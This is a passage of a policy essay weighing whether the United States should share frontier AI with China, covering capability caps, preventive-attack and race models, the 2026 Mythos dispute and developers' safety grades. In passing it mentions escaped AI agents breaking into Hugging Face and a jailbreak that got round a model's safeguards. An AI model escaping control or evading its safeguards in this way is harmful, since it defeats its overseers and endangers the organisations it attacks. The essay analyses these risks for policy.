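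On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder.

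Pachocki suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing blindly among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies would promise not to go below an agreed figure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

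Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could shift its effort to that stage.

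Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At best, a limit could therefore roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and companies that could no longer improve perplexity would have more reason to look for other gains.

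The published figures may do more to reassure China than the limits would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Beijing can also read them and learn how far the Americans have got, but not how they did it, so it has less reason to fear a hidden leap. It does have to take the companies' word for the figures, because outsiders can't measure the perplexity of a closed American model as they can for a base model with public weights.

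A limit that binds both countries could also narrow the capability gap without the United States giving China anything. Suppose American companies reach the limit when China is seven months behind. Chinese developers reach it seven months later. In that time, the Americans have kept improving their models by other means at 52% of the usual speed, so their lead has shrunk by almost half, to a little over three and a half months of ordinary progress.

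But this works only if China accepts the same limit. Otherwise its developers can overtake the Americans, which few politicians in Washington would allow. Altman and Brockman's limits also depend on safeguards, not on China's position, so the gap could widen again once American companies showed they were ready for the next step.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed on much less than the companies propose. In November 2024, their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue and the planned incident channel followed in September 2026.

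Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted some joint guardrails, but didn't say what they would be. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

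The incident channel could be the most useful result. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese company as they broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation could prevent a crisis, but only if the channel is already working and Chinese officials trust what they hear through it. Like the locks on nuclear weapons, the channel and the promises of human control deal with accidents and misunderstandings, but don't restrict what either government may do on purpose.

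### The gap would remain

Supporters of sharing object that the leader would still be ahead. If the United States broke its word, safety methods, promises and escrow would leave China without a frontier system of equal strength. That is why Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory. Patell and Guest partly concede the point. They think their measures would probably not completely reassure an adversary that was convinced the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

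A verified ban on superintelligence answers the objection best, because China would have less to fear if nobody was building it. But such a ban would leave the United States ahead in every kind of AI below the limit. Chinese leaders would know when they signed that the United States would restart the race with a lead if the agreement collapsed.

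## Would sharing make the rival less afraid?

Sharing the United States' best AI with China would remove the lead that China fears, which promises and safety methods can't do. How much this would lower the risk of war depends on how likely China was to attack in the first place and whether its leaders would believe the lead was gone.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Researchers disagree widely about this. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

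In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument for the high estimate, which is that a great power would sabotage or even bomb a rival's superintelligence project because it would fear for its survival.

Burdette and Demelash reached their low estimate by studying three ways such pressures could lead to war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their study, reached the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors they considered: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A state that expects to fall behind has little reason to attack if it thinks the attack would fail or start a nuclear war.

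*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to strike. Chinese leaders might know that an American company was ahead without knowing whether its next model was the one to stop. But this uncertainty could also start a war by mistake, since each side would be watching the other with near-paranoia.

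The low estimate is more convincing for open war than for sabotage, which is less risky and easier to deny. A simple calculation shows how much this difference affects the value of reassurance. Suppose the lagging state's government counts domination by the leading state as a loss of 100. Sabotage has a 20% chance of preventing domination and an expected loss of 1. An open attack has a 50% chance of preventing it, but an expected loss of 20 because of possible retaliation. If the government puts the chance of domination at d, sabotage is worth 20d − 1 to it and an open attack is worth 50d − 20.

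| Chance of domination | Value of sabotage | Value of open attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | −18.5 | Neither |
| 6% | 0.2 | −17 | Sabotage |
| 20% | 3 | −10 | Sabotage |
| 40% | 7 | 0 | Sabotage |
| 80% | 15 | 20 | Open attack |

In this example, halving the rival's fear from 80% to 40% prevents a war, and halving it from 6% to 3% prevents sabotage, but halving it from 40% to 20% changes nothing. To predict the effect of sharing, an analyst therefore has to estimate how afraid the rival is now, as well as how much calmer it would become. If Burdette and Demelash are right, sharing would prevent few open wars because few would happen without it.

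A state can also discourage an attack without giving the rival anything. RAND's study suggests building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. If this raised the expected cost of sabotage from 1 to 2, a rival that saw a 6% chance of domination would leave the data centres alone. But it would be just as afraid as before, and might still rush out unsafe AI of its own.

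The low estimate could also go out of date. According to RAND's study, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this puts government advisers in a difficult position, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Sharing raises a similar problem, because an American president who offered China a frontier model to protect it from domination would be telling Beijing that such models can be used to dominate countries.

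If Burdette and Demelash are also right that a war to keep a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one, much of the danger comes from the leader, and reassuring the rival would not reduce that danger. Sharing would end the monopoly, but a leader willing to share probably would not have started a war to keep it, so sharing would account for only part of the lower risk of such a war.

### Can sharing show good intentions?

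Sharing AI could calm a rival by changing its beliefs about the leader's intentions or by changing the balance of power. Changing those beliefs is harder than it looks. Patell and Guest describe two problems with proving peaceful intentions. They are writing about promises of restraint, but both problems also apply to sharing.

The power shift problem is that whatever the leader gives up now to prove its goodwill may be tiny compared with what it could gain later by dominating everyone else. An aggressive government would therefore accept the loss, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then break its word. Economic growth makes this worse. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a penalty worth 10% of today's output would equal only 1% of the new output.

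Sacrifices that the leader makes immediately, whatever it does later, are especially poor evidence of peaceful intentions. International relations scholars call these sunk costs. A peaceful government would make them to avoid a preventive war, but so would an aggressive one, which has even more to gain from avoiding that war because it expects to dominate its rivals afterwards. Giving away last year's model is a sunk cost. The leader can't get the model back, but it keeps its lead and can still use that lead however it chooses.

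Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten China's survival. If peaceful and aggressive American governments were equally likely to share an older model, China would learn nothing from receiving one, and its estimate would stay at 40%. If a peaceful government would share it 90% of the time and an aggressive one 60% of the time, the estimate would fall to (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 31%. The total risk that China sees would then fall from 6% to 4.6%. This small drop would be enough to stop sabotage in the table above, because a rival at 6% is so close to the threshold.

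Sharing everything would be much better evidence of America's intentions than partial sharing, because an aggressive government would lose the lead it needs to dominate anyone. But if the lead is really gone, those intentions also matter less. Governments are more likely to accept partial sharing, which leaves China relying on American intentions but gives it little evidence of what they are.

The leader could also promise publicly to keep sharing, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment as evidence that the risk of such damage can make assurances credible, but they doubt it would be enough here. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gains, and a country with overwhelming power would have less reason to care what other governments think.

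The other difficulty is that a government's intentions can change, which is known as the type shift problem. New people take office, and those already there may change their minds. Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that any given American president would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. There is then about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of the next three would, however sincere the current one is. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of dominance might itself make a government more aggressive. No official has ever had that much power, so a rival has no past behaviour to judge by and may assume the worst.

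China's intentions could change too, and American leaders would be giving the model to every future Chinese government as well as the present one. Nobody can take back the weights once they are shared, which protects China if the government in Washington changes but also leaves the United States exposed to a change in Beijing.

### Keeping the two sides level

Changing the balance of power avoids most of these problems, because a state doesn't have to trust a rival that is no stronger than it is. But handing over a model makes the two sides equal only in that model.

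The leader might be keeping a better model secret. Patell and Guest think a rival might need to track large amounts of American computing power to be sure that no hidden data centre could train an undisclosed system. The United States would probably not allow that much inspection, so some suspicion would remain. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage, if one was possible. If they received the best known American model but still saw a 15% chance that a hidden one would give the United States that advantage, their total fear would fall from 6% to 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.4, or 1.8%. That is a much larger fall than the older model produced, but it depends on China believing that a hidden model is unlikely.

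Unequal computing power would also give the United States an advantage. On Epoch AI's figures for October 2025, it could run almost five copies of a shared model for every copy that China ran. With that many more copies searching for software flaws, American hackers could find them faster than Chinese defenders could repair them. The United States still might not be able to conquer China, which needs only enough surviving nuclear weapons to make an attack unbearable. A fairly small number of copies might be enough to check the systems that control those weapons. Sharing weights could therefore calm China's fears about survival but leave it worried about spying and economic pressure.

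If China had only hosted access, the United States could end it in a crisis and could also learn a lot from China's requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If a Chinese bank looked for flaws in its own software using an American model under a similar rule, a list of those flaws would stay on American computers for a month. China might therefore decide it was safer without access.

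Even with its own copy of the weights, China might worry that the Americans had secretly altered the model to fail in a war.

### The Mythos dispute

Events in 2026 offer some evidence of what happens when a leader withholds a frontier model. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to a preview of its Mythos model. The company considered wider release too risky because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

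That month, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting an unofficial dialogue there, of the kind that often prepares the way for talks between governments. According to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, the New York Times later reported that the request had alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but this was an inference, and the representative may have had less backing than they thought.

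On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

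Accounts differ on the reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead blamed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which he said Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify software flaws, and says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones.

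The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) and also seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to DW. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said afterwards that the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

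China gained nothing from the order or its end, because Anthropic doesn't allow people to use its products from within China. But Beijing could see that hosted access is a weak guarantee. Customers in friendly countries lost Fable within hours of the order, and the first organisations to get Mythos back were American. The US government had also changed its mind twice in less than three weeks under the same president.

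By August, Chinese officials were growing anxious that someone might use Mythos against their country, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg or The Business Times (*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The officials saw it as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private fear with China's public support for open AI. At the end of the month, China publicly criticised Anthropic and set out terms for the coming AI talks with Washington, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

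These reports support the view that a closed and powerful American model can frighten China. They also show that a frightened laggard may respond in ways far short of bombing a data centre. Yang, Liu and Osawa report that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion after years of relying on its chief executive's own money. Three people familiar with his thinking said the Mythos preview had prompted the change. Officials in Beijing were considering sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted against Chinese ones, but were not preparing any immediate action. A China-linked group was also suspected of trying to get the model by stealth.

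Some Chinese engineers have similar fears about American companies. In September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him explaining that he continues with work he expects to end his own career because other companies would build the same models anyway. Liu was writing about jobs and inequality and said little about war, but his post shows how distrust of whoever is ahead can keep people in a race they dislike.

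We can't tell from this case how China would have reacted if Anthropic had agreed in Singapore to share Mythos. China might have used the model to repair its own software and become less afraid, but the United States would still have had it and could have used it as a weapon. Chinese officials were worried both that the model existed and that they were excluded from it, and access would have fully resolved only the second worry. Anthropic's own warnings may also have caused some of the alarm. If so, a quieter company with the same secret model would have caused less.

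Beijing may also have been less afraid than it seemed. The officials' views reached the press through anonymous sources a few weeks before a summit, when looking worried could have helped China win concessions. A government planning to use Mythos for attacks would have asked for access in the same way as one that wanted to defend itself, which helps explain Washington's reaction.

The timing slightly weakens the case for parity. The Business Times published its report soon after Moonshot AI released a model said to rival some of the best American ones, so Chinese officials were becoming more anxious even as Chinese developers seemed to be catching up. Mythos may still have been well ahead at hacking, which worried the officials most. If so, a rival's fear may depend less on the average gap between the two countries than on the leader's advantage in the most threatening skill. Sharing a model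 with that skill removed would then do little to calm the rival.

### Reagan's offer to Gorbachev

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a defence could strike first and survive any retaliation. Reagan responded by offering to share the technology, but they didn't believe him.

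Reagan repeated his offer to share Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) technology when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record of the talks, Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take it seriously. The United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or machinery for dairies, he said, so giving away its most advanced technology would amount to a second American revolution. Reagan said he would give up SDI if he thought its benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev wanted to limit SDI testing to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

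Gorbachev judged a promise about the future by what the United States was doing at the time, and Chinese leaders could do the same. Because Washington bans the sale of its best AI chips to China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that it would keep sharing its best models. To convince them, the US government would probably have to relax some of its smaller restrictions first.

Gorbachev also faced the type shift problem. Reagan had little more than two years left in office, and a working shield was much further away. Even if Gorbachev had trusted Reagan completely, he would have had to rely on presidents who had not yet been elected.

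Reagan offered to share SDI before anyone had built it, whereas frontier AI models already exist. An American president could hand over model weights this week, and Chinese engineers could test them the same day. Testing would remove any doubt about whether the first transfer was real, but the engineers still would not know whether a better model existed or whether the next one would arrive.

The Soviet Union also became easier to deal with even though the United States kept SDI. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on the programme a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December. One reason was that Soviet scientists, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, argued that fairly cheap countermeasures could defeat a missile shield. Gorbachev had other reasons to want a treaty, including a weak economy, so their advice may not have been decisive.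 But the episode suggests that a rival may become less afraid if it gains confidence in its own defences, even without receiving the technology it feared.

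## Does a smaller gap between rivals make a race safer?

If the United States shared some of its AI but kept its best systems, China might fear an American victory less and so have less reason to hurry. But China would also be closer behind, which would give the United States more reason to hurry. Several models of technology races include both effects, and they differ on when a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one.

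### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

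A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams' capabilities lie at random between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
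|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises it too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. More teams can make the race safer in one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

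Sharing with China would change the gap and the enmity between the rivals, and perhaps what each side knows. It would not add a team, since China is already in the race.

### The gap and the enmity

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version of this model. Each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety, but the better performer doesn't always win. State 1 wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 50.

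As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win. If both states also know each other's capabilities, the result is simple:

- leader's safety = min(1, gap ÷ enmity)
- chance of disaster = 1 − min(1, gap ÷ enmity)

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake it. Suppose the leader's safety is s. If the laggard lets the leader win, the laggard's expected utility is (1 − enmity) × s. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − gap, which is also roughly its expected utility in that case. It will leave the leader alone only if s − gap is no more than (1 − enmity) × s, so s can be no higher than gap ÷ enmity.

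With a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is two thirds and the chance of disaster is one third. The table shows how that changes.

| Change | Gap | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| The gap halves | 0.3 | 0.9 | 67% |
| The gap and the enmity both halve | 0.3 | 0.45 | 33% |
| The gap halves and the enmity falls by two thirds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
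| Only the enmity falls, by one third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |

In this limit, the formula implies that sharing helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. If the gap starts out larger than the enmity, the leader is already taking every precaution and can share until the two are equal without adding risk. Measures that lower enmity without narrowing the gap, such as believable promises of restraint, do better than sharing in this formula.

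Partial sharing probably wouldn't lower enmity that much. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity depends on how hostile two states already are and on how much the winner gains. Even bitter rivals would not take great risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. If the United States gave China last year's model, the gap would shrink, but losing the race to the final system would be as bad for China as before. A promise to share that final system would lower enmity now without changing the gap. Reagan similarly promised to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev didn't believe him.

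### When luck matters more

The fully decisive race is an extreme case. It implies, for instance, that two states that are exactly level and have any enmity at all will take no precautions whatsoever. Solving the model for less decisive races, with enmity held at 0.9 and both capabilities known, gives these chances of disaster:

| Gap | m = 2 | m = 6 | Fully decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6% | 40% | 33% |
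| 0.3 | 3% | 56% | 67% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |

At a decisiveness of 6, halving the gap still makes the race more dangerous, but a fall in enmity of about 27% would cancel the added danger. At a decisiveness of 2, narrowing the gap makes the race safer. The leader takes full precautions at every gap shown, so the only danger is that a careless laggard wins by luck, and a laggard that is closer behind has less need to be careless.

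Much therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as progress becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and speed began to matter more than safety.

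Frontier AI looks more like 1942 in that developers mostly improve on methods they know will work. But the physicists of 1942 knew what they were trying to build. It is much less clear what would count as winning in AI, or whether a lead of a few months would be enough.

### What sharing would reveal

Sharing a model also shows the rival how capable the model is. This can calm the race, because a rival that learns it is far behind may stop trying to win. But if the two states discover they are nearly level, both may drop their precautions, making the race more dangerous.

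Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness (m). In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when both capabilities are known if m is below 6, and when each state knows only its own if m is above 6. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than either of these, but that is hardly an option for countries with well-funded AI companies.

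They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. On this account, honest figures might have prevented a dangerous build-up. The example is not very strong, since the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, long after it learned how few the Soviet Union had in 1961.

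The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

Partial sharing could create the combination that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider most dangerous in a decisive race, a small gap that both sides know about. Sharing a model that an American company had kept for internal use would reveal much more than sharing a released one, because China can already learn a lot about released models from their test scores.

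### A loser can cause a disaster too

In the model so far, only the winner's carelessness matters. This describes AI poorly, because a laggard can lose control of a system without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which overall safety depends partly on the loser. The race is more dangerous in this version because the loser is usually less careful than the winner, and because each state has less reason to take precautions that its rival can undo.

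The case for keeping a wide gap is weaker if the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. In the fully decisive race, the laggard's safety is (1 − enmity) times the leader's, or a tenth of it at an enmity of 0.9. Suppose both states choose as they did in the worked example, but the loser's safety counts for a quarter of the total. The chance of disaster with a gap of 0.6 is then about 48% instead of 33%. If sharing halves both the gap and the enmity, the chance falls to 41%, whereas in the original example it stayed the same. Lower enmity makes both the winner and the loser more careful, and now both effects reduce the risk. The states would not really choose exactly as before, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

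### The frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, which seems to contradict the formula.

In their model, each state gradually learns more about a technology. In every period, it either waits to learn more or deploys what it has. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

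In one numerical example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy equally capable technology at a 1% risk because it understands that technology better. A laggard that strongly fears losing may take the 11% risk while it is behind and become more careful once it has caught up. If it fears losing less, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, which makes the gap safer than a tie. The most dangerous competitor is therefore one that is behind but still able to win.

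China seems to fit that description, since it has capable developers and fears American domination. If so, helping it catch up completely might be safer than leaving it a little behind. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend this as a general policy. They warn that a laggard too weak to gamble becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, and they think reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap.

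The two models differ mainly in what a laggard gains by catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as speed, while *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, treats it as both speed and understanding, which makes the technology safer to use. What the leader shares therefore matters as much as how far it narrows the gap. Sharing model weights alone fits the Emery-Xu model better, because weights give a laggard a powerful system without teaching its engineers much about how to control it. Training know-how and safety methods bring more of the understanding that makes a tie safe in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

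Shared safety methods can also backfire in that model, because states take more risks with safer technology. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy the most powerful version they have if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they wait until they are level and then deploy a milder version. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states would often deploy the dangerous version anyway.

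### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work leaves out the gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal competitors, so it can't show what happens when a trailing rival catches up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* found that the temptation to cut corners is greatest near a tie. In its account, when the gap is wider, a leader that fears losing control of its AI may pause because it is confident of winning, while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it. If both states think a loss of control would be bad enough, both pause.

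*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical reason to think that catching up can make a race safer. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leader gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. In one possible outcome, the leader slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research.

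Whether firms that are level can keep to a safe pace depends on the risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. If the index of disaster risk is below 0.5, the firms can't keep to a safe pace even when they are level. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, they can still keep to a safe pace, but both always racing at full speed is no longer stable. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

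In this model, cooperation begins when the rivals are tied. Sharing could bring the follower level without a race to catch up. It could also reveal the leader's hidden work, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal new models for longer. But they count only the danger from the more advanced firm, so in their model a reckless follower does no harm until it takes the lead. They also study profit-seeking companies, although they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

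There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people act as companies in a two-player race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of losing everything if they won or tied. For a player who chose unsafe development in every round, that chance reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

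Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Players also copied each other. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 80%.

This fits the picture of the frustrated laggard but supports it only weakly. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players were no more careful. The findings about position came from looking through the data afterwards, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Players' positions also resulted from their own earlier choices. Finally, a reckless player endangered only themselves, whereas recklessness in a race for frontier AI might harm everyone.

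### If sharing is complete

People who favour full sharing can reply that all of this concerns a race, which complete and continuing sharing would end. If both states received every advance either one made, neither would lose anything when the other succeeded, so enmity would be close to zero. A laggard with no enmity would gain nothing by overtaking a careful leader, so both could take full precautions even when they were level.

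Armstrong and colleagues partly support this reply. They recommend sharing technologies and merging projects to lower enmity, and mergers also reduce the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib want would combine a merger with full sharing.

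The reply is sound if the sharing is complete and both sides expect it to last, but the period before that is dangerous. Suppose the United States narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.1, but China doubts that the sharing will continue, so its enmity falls only from 0.9 to 0.5. In the fully decisive race, the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 80%. It falls to zero once China's enmity is 0.1 or lower. But if a new president stops sharing before then, the two countries are left in a close race with most of their hostility intact.

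A leader could reduce this danger by making the largest transfers only after the rival has good reason to trust the arrangement. It could also keep the gap constant, as in the pact where the laggard stops its own research, but the laggard would then have to accept second place.

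## How much danger does one more holder add?

In the race models, each state chooses how careful to be. To judge how careful China would be with an American frontier model, an analyst has to look at what Chinese developers do now. Some of the best evidence comes from the American government, which is competing with them.

### How careful are Chinese developers?

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The scores follow the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0. The last column shows the grade for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control.

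| Company | Country | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
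| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78, or 1.33 without Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese companies average 0.74. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports a larger effect than these averages show, with most of the difference between the two countries disappearing when those two companies are left out. This is a fair objection to the claim that American developers are careful as a group. But the danger China would add depends on how careful China is, even though some American companies may be careless.

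The index may underrate a company that is careful but says little about it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. DeepSeek also lost marks for having no published safety framework, but it published one on 3 December. But the panel thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts, and a military unit running a shared model might not have to follow the rules that bind companies.

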